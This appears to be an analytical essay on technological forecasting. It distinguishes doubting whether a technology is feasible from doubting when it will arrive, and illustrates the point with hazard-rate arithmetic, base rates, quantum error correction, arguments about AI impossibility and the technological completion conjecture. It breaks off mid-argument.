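# Doubting whether or doubting when: scepticism about future technologies and the base rates of transformative change

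## Two different doubts about a future technology

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict which technologies people will develop, and when. Much of it concerns things that nobody has yet built, such as commercial fusion power plants or settlements on other planets. Someone who doubts such a forecast may hold either of two beliefs. Feasibility doubt is the belief that nobody can ever make the technology work, however long or hard they try. Timescale doubt is the belief that people can make it work, but that it will arrive later than others expect. The two are easy to confuse because, in conversation, people tend to express both as "not any time soon".

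Two invented forecasters, Nora and Lars, each give a certain technology an 8% chance of arriving within 25 years. Nora thinks there is a 90% chance that it will never arrive (the "probability of never"). If it does arrive, she thinks there is an 80% chance that it will do so within 25 years, and 80% of the remaining 10% is 8%. Lars puts the probability of never at zero. He is sure the technology will arrive but thinks it will probably take centuries.

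Extending their forecasts beyond 25 years requires an assumption about the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next unit of time given that it has not happened yet. The simplest assumption is a constant rate. Lars's 8% then works out at about one chance in 300 each year. He sees a 92% chance that the technology does not arrive in any given 25-year period. Since 200 years contain eight such periods, his chance of no arrival in that time is 0.92 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 51%, which leaves a 49% chance of arrival. Nora's hazard rate is about 6% a year if the technology is possible and zero if it is not. Her total chance of arrival is close to its 10% limit after 50 years and hardly rises after that.

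| Years from now | Nora: chance of arrival by then | Lars: chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 3% |
| 25 | 8% | 8% |
| 50 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 10% | 28% |
| 200 | 10% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 96% |

Real hazard rates vary with funding, skill and interest, so the figures in Lars's column are only as reliable as the assumption behind them. Nora's 10% ceiling does not depend on that assumption.

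### What a near deadline can show

Suppose someone asks both forecasters how likely the technology is to arrive within 25 years, waits, and scores their answers. Both said 8%, so they get the same score whatever happens, and the scores can't help an observer choose between them. A ten-year deadline is hardly better, because the forecasts are still close, at 5% and 3%.

A long wait is also weaker evidence for Nora's view than it seems. An observer who starts out evenly divided between Nora and Lars should be only about 64% confident in Nora's view after 200 years without the technology, because Lars gave a 51% chance to nothing happening by then. Reaching 96% would take roughly 1,000 years without it. A late arrival would settle the question much faster. An arrival in year 150, for example, would all but refute Nora, because she gives only about one chance in 6,000 to the technology first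 appearing after year 100.

A dispute about artificial intelligence has a similar structure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in the spring of 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and the 11 concerned participants were specialists. At the end, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 20%.

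The sceptics do not think that powerful AI is impossible. Both they and the concerned group put about 90% on AI outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next 1,000 years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The concerned group placed most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the millennium. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some of the agreement over 1,000 years comes from a wider definition of harm, which included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The four-century gap between the median dates is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that doubt about timescales accounts for a good part of the dispute.

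The participants also searched for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the two sides closer. They estimated that one of the best would close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

Forecasters who were accurate on short-range questions did not share a particular view of the distant future either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks back at a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. When 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, the correlations between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero. Those questions were a rather weak test of skill, since many concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change. The questions due in 2030 may better distinguish skilled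 forecasters from the rest.

### Different evidence and different plans

If waiting is such a poor test, we need evidence about the reason for each doubt. Suppose a laboratory demonstrates a prototype that proves the technology can work but gives no hint of how soon anyone could finish it. Nora's 90% probability that the technology will never arrive falls to zero, and her forecast for the next 25 years rises from 8% to 80%. Lars stays at 8% because he never doubted that the technology could work, so Nora is now much more optimistic than he is, although she began as the more extreme sceptic.

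Suppose instead that governments invest heavily in the field and the hazard rate triples. Lars's forecast for the next 25 years rises from 8% to 22%. Nora's rises only to just under 10%, because faster progress cannot raise it above the probability she assigns to the technology being possible.

A law of nature that forbids a device, or a working example of the device, is evidence about whether it is possible, while budgets, rates of progress and the time that comparable projects took are mainly evidence about how long it would take. People who confuse the two can argue for years without persuading each other, as when one side shows growth curves to an opponent who doubts that the technology can exist. Something similar happened in the 2023 project. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive but would have changed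 their forecasts after real-world demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group were about research on making AI systems behave as intended. The two groups were uncertain about different things, so resolving one group's uncertainty would often not have changed the other's view.

The two doubts also lead to different plans, but only over long periods. An official with a ten-year budget can treat Nora and Lars as giving nearly the same advice. An engineer designing a store for waste that stays dangerous for 1,000 years would plan differently depending on which of them is right, because the chance that the technology appears in that time is 10% for one and 96% for the other.

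Nora's view favours spending a little on watching for signs that the technology works, and keeping money ready to spend quickly if they appear. If 25 years pass with no sign, her probability that it will never arrive rises to 98% and her probability that it will arrive in the following 25 years falls below 2%, so she has good reason to wind the effort down. Lars assumes a constant hazard rate, so he gives the technology an 8% chance of arriving in the next 25 years however many years have already passed, and he has no such reason to stop. He also probably has time before it arrives, which favours investments that keep their value, such as basic research and durable institutions.

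Expecting a technology to arrive late does not settle how much to do about it now. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson, an economist, argued that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into the risks of AI, since people would know more about the problem later and resources spent early have other uses. Baumann (2017), writing about the risk that future technology will cause suffering on an astronomical scale, recommends starting now even if the technology is far off. He expects technological progress to continue unless humanity goes extinct or civilisation collapses, and he holds that suffering matters equally whenever it occurs. His recommendations include broad work on values and institutions, which could help even if nobody can predict the details. The two disagree about the value of early work, but someone with Nora's doubt would object to both that the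 event they are preparing for will probably never happen.

### Base rates and the outside view

Forecasters can arrive at numbers such as Nora's 90% or Lars's one in 300 by studying the technology itself or by looking up what happened in similar cases. A base rate is how often an event has happened in a class of comparable past cases, called the reference class. A forecast based on this record takes the outside view, while one based on the details of the case at hand takes the inside view. Kelly and Simmons (2015), in *People can take the outside view*, phrase the inside view as the question "What will happen this time?" and the outside view as "What usually happens?"

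The best-known example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* how he assembled a team in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of work, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take. The answers, including that of Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, ran from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Fox how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox realised that about 40% had never finished. Of those that did, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

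Fox's answer gave the team reason to doubt both whether they would finish and when. As a forecast, it gives no chance of a finished textbook before year seven and a 60% chance by year ten, with no increase after that. The remaining 40% represents teams that gave up, not teams that attempted something impossible. Fox's colleagues had been arguing over a few months either way, and none of them had considered failure. The team carried on regardless and finished eight years later, but by then the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the textbook. Fox was working from memory and a handful of cases, and Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of the base-rate forecast a fluke. The story does illustrate how people can know the relevant record and not think to consult it.

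Kahneman and Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), traced such errors to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique, which leads people to anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, had already contrasted an "internal" with an "external" approach and explained why plans based on the internal one run late. A building is finished on schedule only if no delivery fails, no strike begins and no storm arrives. Each setback is unlikely, but if ten independent setbacks each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 65%. Past completion times already include the effects of such setbacks, so a planner who uses them doesn't have to foresee any.

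The outside view can still use the details of the case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the average of the reference class and moving towards one's own estimate, by an amount that depends on how well such estimates predict outcomes. In their example, an editor expects a new book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The editor believes that, given two manuscripts, he would pick the better seller 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, a rough measure of predictive skill that is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect foresight. The corrected forecast is therefore 0.6 of the way from 4,000 to 12,000, or 8,800 copies.

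Planners have since turned the approach into a routine called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association encouraging its members in 2005 to use it alongside traditional methods. The phrase "outside view" has spread beyond that routine. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people now apply the phrase to so many kinds of reasoning that they would do better to drop it. His complaint is fair, since in its narrow sense the term covers only forecasts based on how often similar events have happened in similar situations.

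The method is hard to apply to long-range forecasts of technology. Kahneman and Tversky warned that directly relevant records are always missing in long-term forecasting, and gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a problem where the expert has only the details of the case. They suggested that changing the question sometimes helps. Development projects in unrelated fields, for example, are hard to compare by cost but easier to compare by the percentage by which they went over budget. Even a rough record may be useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts of human-level AI, points out that models built from technical details may all share the same errors, and treats base rates from technological development more broadly as a check on them.

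The usual reference class for the largest changes is transformative change, meaning a change in how people live and produce on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The standard cases are language, agriculture and industrialisation. Language let people pass on detailed knowledge of things their listeners had never seen. Agriculture, as Baumann notes, supported denser populations and trade routes between regions. Industrialisation moved much of production from muscle to machines and overturned traditional ways of living.

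Scholars disagree about which changes belong on the list. Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) divides economic history into hunting, farming and industry, while Lenton and Scheffer's *Spread of the cycles* lists the use of fire, agriculture, the rise of complex states and industrialisation. With so few cases, adding or dropping one changes the base rate considerably. Fox remembered the teams that gave up as well as the ones that finished, but these lists contain only changes that took place. This matters for Nora and Lars because the lists can help to estimate a hazard rate but, without a count of failures, not a probability of never.

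## What it means to call a technology feasible

Nora's reason for giving "never" a 90% chance could be a belief that a law of nature forbids the technology, or only that it would cost more than anyone will ever pay. People who call a technology feasible may be making any of five claims.

| Claim | What it means | Something that fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | Its description contains no contradiction | A program that works out, for every program, whether it will ever stop |
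| Physically allowed | It breaks no law of nature | A perpetual motion machine |
| Buildable | People could gain the knowledge and skill to make it | A machine that breaks any strong cipher by trying every key |
| Worth its cost | Its benefits exceed the resources it uses | Gold made from lead |
| Wanted enough | People with the means to build it choose to do so | A cloned human baby |

Anything that can be built is physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible. Cost and demand do not fit into that order, because governments sometimes pay for technologies that lose money and societies sometimes reject technologies they could build. Biologists have cloned sheep and monkeys and could probably clone people, for example, but many countries have banned human cloning.

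A speaker can grant that a technology is technically feasible and still doubt that it is economically worthwhile. Quantum key distribution, for example, lets two people share a secret key by sending each other particles of light. *Congrats to Bennett and Brassard on the Turing Award!* (Aaronson, 2026) describes one such scheme as technologically feasible but lacking an economic niche, since conventional encryption already exists. *Scalable logical qubits* (Troyer, Nayak and Martinis, 2026) reports that DARPA, the American defence research agency, calls a quantum computer "utility-scale" only once the value of a computation exceeds the cost of performing it.

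To doubt that a technology is feasible is to doubt that it is logically possible, physically allowed or buildable. Doubts about cost and demand also add to the probability of never, but different evidence bears on them. A prototype cut Nora's probability of never from 90% to zero because she doubted only whether the technology could work. Suppose instead that her 90% had been a 60% chance that nobody can build it and a 30% chance that people could build it but never will, because of the cost. The prototype would rule out only the first possibility. The 30% would then be three-quarters of the remaining 40%, so her probability of never would still be 75%.

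### Feasibility by degree

Political philosophers face the same ambiguity when they ask whether a reform is feasible. Lawford-Smith (2011) pointed out that if feasibility meant only conceptual or metaphysical possibility, almost every proposal would pass, including those of anarchists and communists. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about, and they offer two tests. Under the yes-or-no test, it is feasible if bringing it about would not conflict with any hard constraint, such as a law of logic or nature. Under the test by degree, its feasibility depends on how probable success is given soft constraints, such as economic conditions and institutions, which people can change. Guillery, in a thesis on feasibility, argues against yes-or-no definitions, including theirs.

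Both tests seem useful for technology. Physical law either permits a device or does not, while cost and skill make some permitted devices much harder to produce than others. Neither test gives a forecast, though. Nora's 10% chance of arrival is a degree of belief, which she may hold even about a yes-or-no question. A probability of success also normally assumes that somebody tries. If a project has an 80% chance of success when attempted, but only a 10% chance of being attempted, its overall chance of success is 8%. The overall chance is also 8% for a project with an 80% chance of being attempted and a 10% chance of success if it is. A sponsor would help the first project much more than the second, which needs a better idea.

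### Deutsch's claim that knowledge is the only obstacle

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can achieve any physical transformation that the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge. *All Problems Are Solvable* records a version of his reasoning from a conversation with the writer Sam Harris. If something remained unachievable even for people with complete knowledge, that fact would itself be a regularity of nature, which the laws of nature could explain. Those laws would therefore forbid it. One example in Deutsch's book is a simple fusion reactor, which is beyond present technology although physicists are confident that no law rules it out.

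The claim can sound like a tautology, since of course we can solve a problem if we know how. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises this objection and replies that the claim's substance is that no other barriers exist. The reply is fair, but it relies heavily on the phrase "given the right knowledge".

Encrypted messages show that a task can be physically possible even when an outsider has no practical way to find the knowledge it requires. Anyone who has the key to a message can read it in a moment, so reading it breaks no law of physics. But a 256-bit key is one of about 10^77 possibilities. If the cipher has no weakness, a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10^51 years on average to find the right one, and the universe is only about 10^10 years old.

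Deutsch could answer that the laws of physics do forbid the search, because they limit how fast anyone can compute. That saves his claim, but "forbidden by law" now includes limits on search that appear in no list of physical laws. An engineer can no longer conclude that a device is buildable merely because it conserves energy and stays below the speed of light. Deutsch's argument is more useful as a challenge to the sceptic, who must say which regularity of nature prevents the technology. The Wolf Report notes that the principle does not mean that anyone can solve a problem within a certain time, so Lars could accept all of it. The principle also leaves open whether people will eventually build everything they could build.

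### What counts as evidence

The simplest evidence that something is physically possible is a working example in nature. Living cells contain molecular machines that assemble proteins with atomic precision, so assembly that precise is possible. Cells are weaker evidence of what engineers can build, because they work in water with a limited set of building blocks. They do not show that a factory could assemble diamond atom by atom. Similarly, the Sun shows that fusion releases energy, but its gravity confines the fuel, and no power plant could have enough mass to do the same.

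When nature offers no example of a technology, an engineer can check a design against known physics. The nanotechnology researcher K. Eric Drexler calls this exploratory engineering. According to LessWrong's *exploratory engineering*, it leads to an understanding of what future manufacturing could produce, rather than to a product as ordinary design does. Drexler aims to set lower bounds on what future engineers could achieve. If a cautious design works on paper using only well-established physics, engineers with better tools should be able to do at least as well.

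Drexler's example, quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), is the space rocket. Early in the twentieth century nobody had the engineering expertise or metalworking techniques to build large aerospace vehicles, but physicists already understood rocket propulsion. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, had published the main equation in 1903. A rocket's change in speed equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its full mass divided by its empty mass. Reaching orbit takes a change in speed of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must weigh roughly 8.5 times as much full as empty. That ratio is demanding, but ordinary metals are strong enough to achieve it, especially if the rocket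 drops empty tanks on the way up.

In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler describes such work as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law". This timelessness is also a limitation, because a sound design doesn't show when the technology will arrive and need not include a way to make the parts. WordDisk's *Exploratory engineering* reports that critics dismiss the practice as armchair speculation. Their main example is molecular nanotechnology, where many designs depend on an unspecified "assembler breakthrough". The announcement of a lecture by Drexler, Oxford Martin School's *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013), is suitably modest, promising answers to a "limited yet illuminating range of questions".

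An impossibility proof deduces from stated premises that a device cannot exist. It can mislead if a premise is false, or if readers take the conclusion to cover more than it does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (Kalai, 2026) quotes a comment by the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich, who recalls that people in the 1960s took such results to mean that a task was hopeless in practice. They were wrong, and relatively simple tools now determine whether programs in the language C will stop. Gurevich adds that possibility proofs can mislead too. A method by the logician Alfred Tarski can in principle decide every statement in a basic theory of the real numbers, but it has almost no practical use.

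### Perpetual motion and gold from lead

Perpetual motion is the clearest case in which sceptics are justified in saying "never". Some designs are supposed to give out more energy than they take in, which would violate the conservation of energy. Others are supposed to draw heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turn all of it into work, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. A physicist can therefore reject a new design without finding the faulty part.

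Physicists are confident enough that perpetual motion is impossible to derive other results from it. *perpetual motion of the 21st century* (2012) describes a machine that Hermann Bondi designed in 1960 to illustrate gravity's effect on time. A belt carries atoms, and those on one side have extra energy, which makes them slightly heavier, so that side sinks. At the bottom, the atoms release the energy as light, which travels up to recharge the atoms at the top. If the light arrived with all its energy, the belt would turn for ever. Since that is impossible, light must lose energy as it climbs, and experiments confirm that it does.

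Nineteenth-century chemists thought the alchemists' goal of turning lead into gold was hopeless. They were right that chemistry could not do it, because chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms and leave the nuclei unchanged. But a lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, so removing three protons from lead produces gold. In 2025 the ALICE collaboration, which runs a detector at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, reported measurements of this process. When two lead nuclei narrowly miss each other at nearly the speed of light, their electromagnetic fields can knock protons out. The collaboration estimated that collisions at CERN between 2015 and 2018 produced about 86 billion gold nuclei, which together weighed 29 trillionths of a gram and broke up almost immediately when they hit the equipment. At that rate, producing one gram would take more than 100 billion years.

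Making gold from lead is therefore logically possible, physically allowed and something people have done, but it costs vastly more than the gold is worth. The chemists who said it could never be done were right about the methods they knew, but physicists later found a different one. The cost also depends on the method. In 2025 the start-up Marathon Fusion proposed making gold from mercury as a by-product of fusion power, which might be profitable if such plants existed.

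### Large quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. Qubits can also become entangled, so that describing each one separately does not fully describe them together. A quantum computer could factor large numbers in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer using any known method, but noise causes errors in its operations. Troyer and colleagues expect the first useful applications to need more than 100 qubits with error rates of about one in ten billion. Aaronson writes in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that several kinds of hardware can now perform two-qubit operations with an error rate below one in 1,000.

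Engineers hope to close the gap with error correction, which spreads one "logical" qubit over many physical ones. The threshold theorem, which several groups proved in the 1990s, guarantees that this works if physical errors are rare enough and not too strongly correlated. For common codes, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2), where p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold, and d is the code distance, an odd number that measures redundancy. A code of distance d can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors at once. Increasing d by 2 divides the logical error rate by about p_th/p.

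The mathematician Gil Kalai thinks that nobody will ever build such a machine. He accepts quantum mechanics but holds that computationally superior quantum computers are "inherently impossible". One of his two arguments concerns correlated noise. Suppose an engineer entangles two qubits indirectly, through a third, using two operations that each have a 0.5% chance of scrambling the pair they act on. In the standard noise model, both end qubits are scrambled together only if both operations fail, which happens 0.0025% of the time. Kalai conjectures instead that any two entangled qubits suffer joint errors at a rate comparable to that of a direct operation.

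If that is true of most pairs in a large machine, errors must arrive in bursts. Kalai illustrates this with a simple model in which each pair has a small chance t of an error, split evenly between the first qubit alone, the second alone and both together. The chance that at least a quarter of a large machine's qubits fail at once is then at least about 0.22t, however many qubits it has, so adding qubits could not protect against such bursts. If errors were independent, that chance would shrink exponentially as the machine grew.

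Kalai's other argument, in *The Argument against Quantum Computers* (2019), assumes only standard noise. It holds that noisy quantum devices without error correction can perform only a very weak class of computation, well within the reach of ordinary computers. Good quantum error correction is harder than outperforming ordinary computers, so these devices cannot achieve it either. The class is still strong enough for basic classical error correction, which explains why ordinary computers work. Kalai concludes that efforts to reduce noise will run into a barrier. He concedes that one step is weak, because it draws conclusions about small devices from mathematics about devices that grow without limit.

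He also predicted in 2019 that attempts to create distance-5 surface codes, a standard type of error-correcting code, would fail, and that the difficulties would already be evident at distance 3. Google has since run a distance-7 surface code on 101 physical qubits. *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026) gives its error rate as about 0.143% per correction cycle, falling by a factor of 2.14 with each step in distance. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on a processor made by Quantinuum. Errors there fell about twelvefold per step, to roughly five in a million per cycle at distance 7, although the last figure rests on only three failures in 29,000 runs. If the trends continued, Google's code would reach one error in ten billion at distance 51 and Quantinuum's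 at distance 17.

The Quantinuum result is also evidence about correlated noise. Lavasani and colleagues found no significant correlations between errors more than one cycle apart, but Kalai's conjecture is mainly about errors that strike many qubits at once. The logical qubit's low failure rate is more relevant to his conjecture. In Kalai's simple model, with t at 0.1%, a quarter or more of the 37 data qubits would fail together about once in 4,000 cycles. Many of those bursts would overwhelm a code that can correct three errors, yet the logical qubit failed only about once in 200,000 cycles. The comparison is rough because the model is only an illustration and Kalai's t differs from the total error of an operation.

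Experiments that test whether quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones could refute his other argument. In an April 2026 interview with Boger, Kalai said that Google's 2019 experiment of this kind would refute him if its result held up, but that he had found it inconclusive in his own statistical analysis. He said the error-correction results were not yet strong enough to refute him either. Later that year, a team from IBM and the University of Chicago ran a calculation on 70 logical qubits in 15 minutes. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reports that the calculation was not practical for ordinary computers and that encoding cut error rates to about a tenth of the physical ones.

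Craig Gidney, who works on quantum error correction, is confident that Kalai is wrong but warns against declaring victory too soon. In a comment on Aaronson's post, he noted that ordinary errors in existing experiments are frequent enough to hide rarer, more harmful ones. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) describes how Google's team found such errors in a simpler code that guards against only one type of error. Bursts about once an hour kept the error rate from falling below about one in ten billion. Gidney will declare victory at one error in a trillion logical operations, and he sees a better than 90% chance that some group will reach that before 2030.

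Kalai thinks large quantum computers will never work, but his case is weaker than the one against perpetual motion. He does not expect a mathematical proof of impossibility or a derivation from any universally accepted physical principle. In Deutsch's terms, he is proposing a law of nature that nobody has yet confirmed. Aaronson, in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, writes that it would be "shocking and revolutionary" if large quantum computers turned out to be impossible. The results so far favour Aaronson, because the barrier Kalai predicted has not appeared where he first placed it. Another critic, the philosopher Amit Hagar, said in reply to Aaronson's post that he doubts the standard assumptions about noise but, unlike Kalai, rules nothing out.

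### Human-level machine intelligence

The human brain proves that a physical system can be intelligent, but it leaves open whether a digital computer can be and whether engineers could find the right program. The main arguments that computers will never be intelligent concern these two questions.

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computer program can reproduce human understanding. He started from Kurt Gödel's theorem that for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. If a program captured everything a mathematician could ever establish, and the mathematician knew the program and knew that it was sound, then the mathematician could construct such a statement for the program and see that it was true. The program could not prove that statement, so it would not have captured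 everything the mathematician could establish. Penrose concluded that understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate.

The usual reply is that the mathematician may be unable to know that the program is sound. People make mistakes, and a program equivalent to a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to verify. If so, the argument shows only that we could not prove that we are a particular sound program, and we could still be one.

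AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Kalai takes recent progress as a sign that aspects of mathematical creativity "may be more algorithmic than we had imagined". These proofs show that a machine can do outstanding mathematics whether or not it understands in Penrose's sense, and most forecasts are about what machines can do. They do not refute Penrose, because a computer could in principle find any provable theorem by searching through all possible proofs.

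Unlike Penrose, Iris van Rooij and colleagues accept in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that human thought may be a form of computation, and that human-level AI is therefore possible in principle. They dispute the claim that people could build it by training programs on data. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and collect as many examples of human behaviour as time allows. The engineer needs a program that chooses human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance would, and such a program is known to exist. These conditions are far easier than real ones. They prove that even so, no method can reliably find such a program in a practical amount of time, unless a widely held conjecture about hard computational problems is false. On this view, existing AI systems are at best "decoys" that resemble human thought in some situations.

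Michael Guerzhoy replied in 2024 that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof covers every pattern of behaviour that a program of limited size could produce, including those with no structure a learner could exploit. Human behaviour may be much easier to learn than the worst of these, and particular learning methods may suit it well. The theorem is also about imitating people, but a machine could match human abilities without behaving as people do. The success of systems trained on human text suggests that the worst case is a poor guide to human behaviour, although it does not show that such training can reach every human ability.

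In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that computers can't reproduce what the brain and nervous system do, because mathematicians can't model such complex systems accurately enough. These systems change constantly, interact with their surroundings and never settle into a fixed pattern. Open-ended conversation is one of the book's main examples. What a person says next depends on both speakers' histories, intentions and circumstances, so they argue that no sample of past conversations represents future ones, and that a program trained on such a sample should fail when a conversation takes a new turn.

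William Rapaport, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), answered that this shows at most that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and that a machine may not need a perfect model of the brain to be intelligent. People now discuss unfamiliar subjects with AI systems at length, and nobody had to model a brain to make that possible, which supports his reply. Landgrebe and Smith can still point out that these systems make mistakes few people would make. But to support a "never", they would need to name an ability that no amount of further work could supply. Otherwise the mistakes are only a reason to expect human-level AI later, which Lars would accept.

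## Whether feasible technologies always arrive in the end

Lars assigns zero probability to the technology never arriving. To defend that, he has to show that people can build it and that somebody eventually will. The best-known argument for the second point is the technological completion conjecture, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). According to the conjecture, unless people effectively stop doing science and developing technology, they will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

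The conjecture is narrower than it first sounds. "Possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. A capability is something people can do, such as fly, rather than a particular machine for doing it, and people can obtain a capability without ever using it. The conjecture has no date attached, and it applies only if research does not effectively end. Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. How you pour determines where the piles rise first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills.

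Bostrom notes that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be so difficult that people never achieve it, however long they work on it. Reading a well-encrypted message without the key may be an example. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues in other fields.

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that nobody can build everything, because time and resources are finite and the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a machine has 100 parts and each can be one of ten kinds, there are 10^100 designs, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Sandberg considers this objection uninteresting and asks instead whether an advanced civilisation could achieve any significant capability that it needed or wanted. His reply depends on limiting the claim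 to "important basic" capabilities. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* drops that limit and extends the claim to every capability that the laws of physics allow, which is much harder to defend.

### The argument in four premises

For a single technology, the reasoning needs four premises:

1. The technology is possible.
2. A path of attainable steps leads to it from what people can do now.
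3. Effort continues for long enough to complete the path.
4. Nobody blocks it for good.

A forecaster who is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 66% sure that all four hold.

It is easy to overlook that a feasible technology still needs a path leading to it. Sandberg gives the example of telescopes, which nobody could make without clear glass. In 1714 the Swedish thinker Emanuel Swedenborg observed that heavier-than-air flight would require engines with enough force for their weight, which identified the missing step almost two centuries before anyone supplied it. Critics say the designers of molecular nanotechnology have not specified the missing step in their own case.

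Bostrom answers that a technology rarely depends on a single path. People may reach it indirectly, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make a neglected route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. This argument is persuasive for flight, because engineers had many other reasons to improve engines. It is less persuasive where the intermediate steps have no other use, since somebody then has to fund all of them for the sake of the final technology.

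### Machine intelligence and space settlement

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) makes a similar argument about machine intelligence and gives a timescale. He argues that, "absent defeaters", machines at least as intelligent as an average person will exist within centuries. Machines more intelligent than any person would follow within decades, and vastly more intelligent ones within decades of that. His main argument for the first step is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that an emulation would be intelligent. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

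A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He does not count everything that might prevent the outcome, because the claim would then be nearly trivial.

Bostrom and Chalmers treat deliberate restraint differently. If governments permanently banned AI while other research continued, and some important capability could be obtained only through AI, Bostrom's conjecture would be false. Chalmers's conclusion would survive because it applies only if there are no defeaters, and a ban is a defeater. His claim is safer in that respect, but using it to make a forecast also requires estimating the chance of a defeater. Someone who accepts the claim with 90% confidence, and sees a 30% chance of a defeater that rules out arrival, should put the chance of machine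 intelligence at 63%.

The claim is also easier to defend because it allows centuries. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers answers Igor Aleksander's objection that existing AI was far from human level. He says this may cast doubt on arrival within years, and perhaps decades, but does little against a claim about centuries. He allows until the end of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". The fastest progress since then has come from machine learning, which he had listed as an alternative to emulation, so Bostrom's point about multiple paths applies here too.

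Baumann reasons the same way about space in his essay on future suffering. He doesn't expect technological progress to stop soon, barring catastrophe, so he infers that space colonisation will probably become feasible at some point. In the notes, he calls a published 19% estimate for extinction or collapse too high. He treats whether many people will want to settle space as a separate question.

Baumann assumes that space settlement is possible and that a path leads to it. Both assumptions seem reasonable, since people already live in orbit for months at a time. The step from "not soon" to "at some point" is weaker. Progress could continue for another century and still stop before anyone could sustain a settlement without supplies from Earth. Baumann's "probably" allows for some of this risk, but he does not say how much.

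### Why a chance every year may not be enough

It is tempting to argue that if a technology has some chance of arriving every year, it must arrive eventually. That is true if the chance stays the same, but it can be false if the chance falls. The general formula is

P(ever arrives) = 1 − exp(−H),

where H is the sum of the hazard rate over all future time. The exponential appears because the chances of getting through successive periods without an arrival multiply together, so the hazards in the exponent add up.

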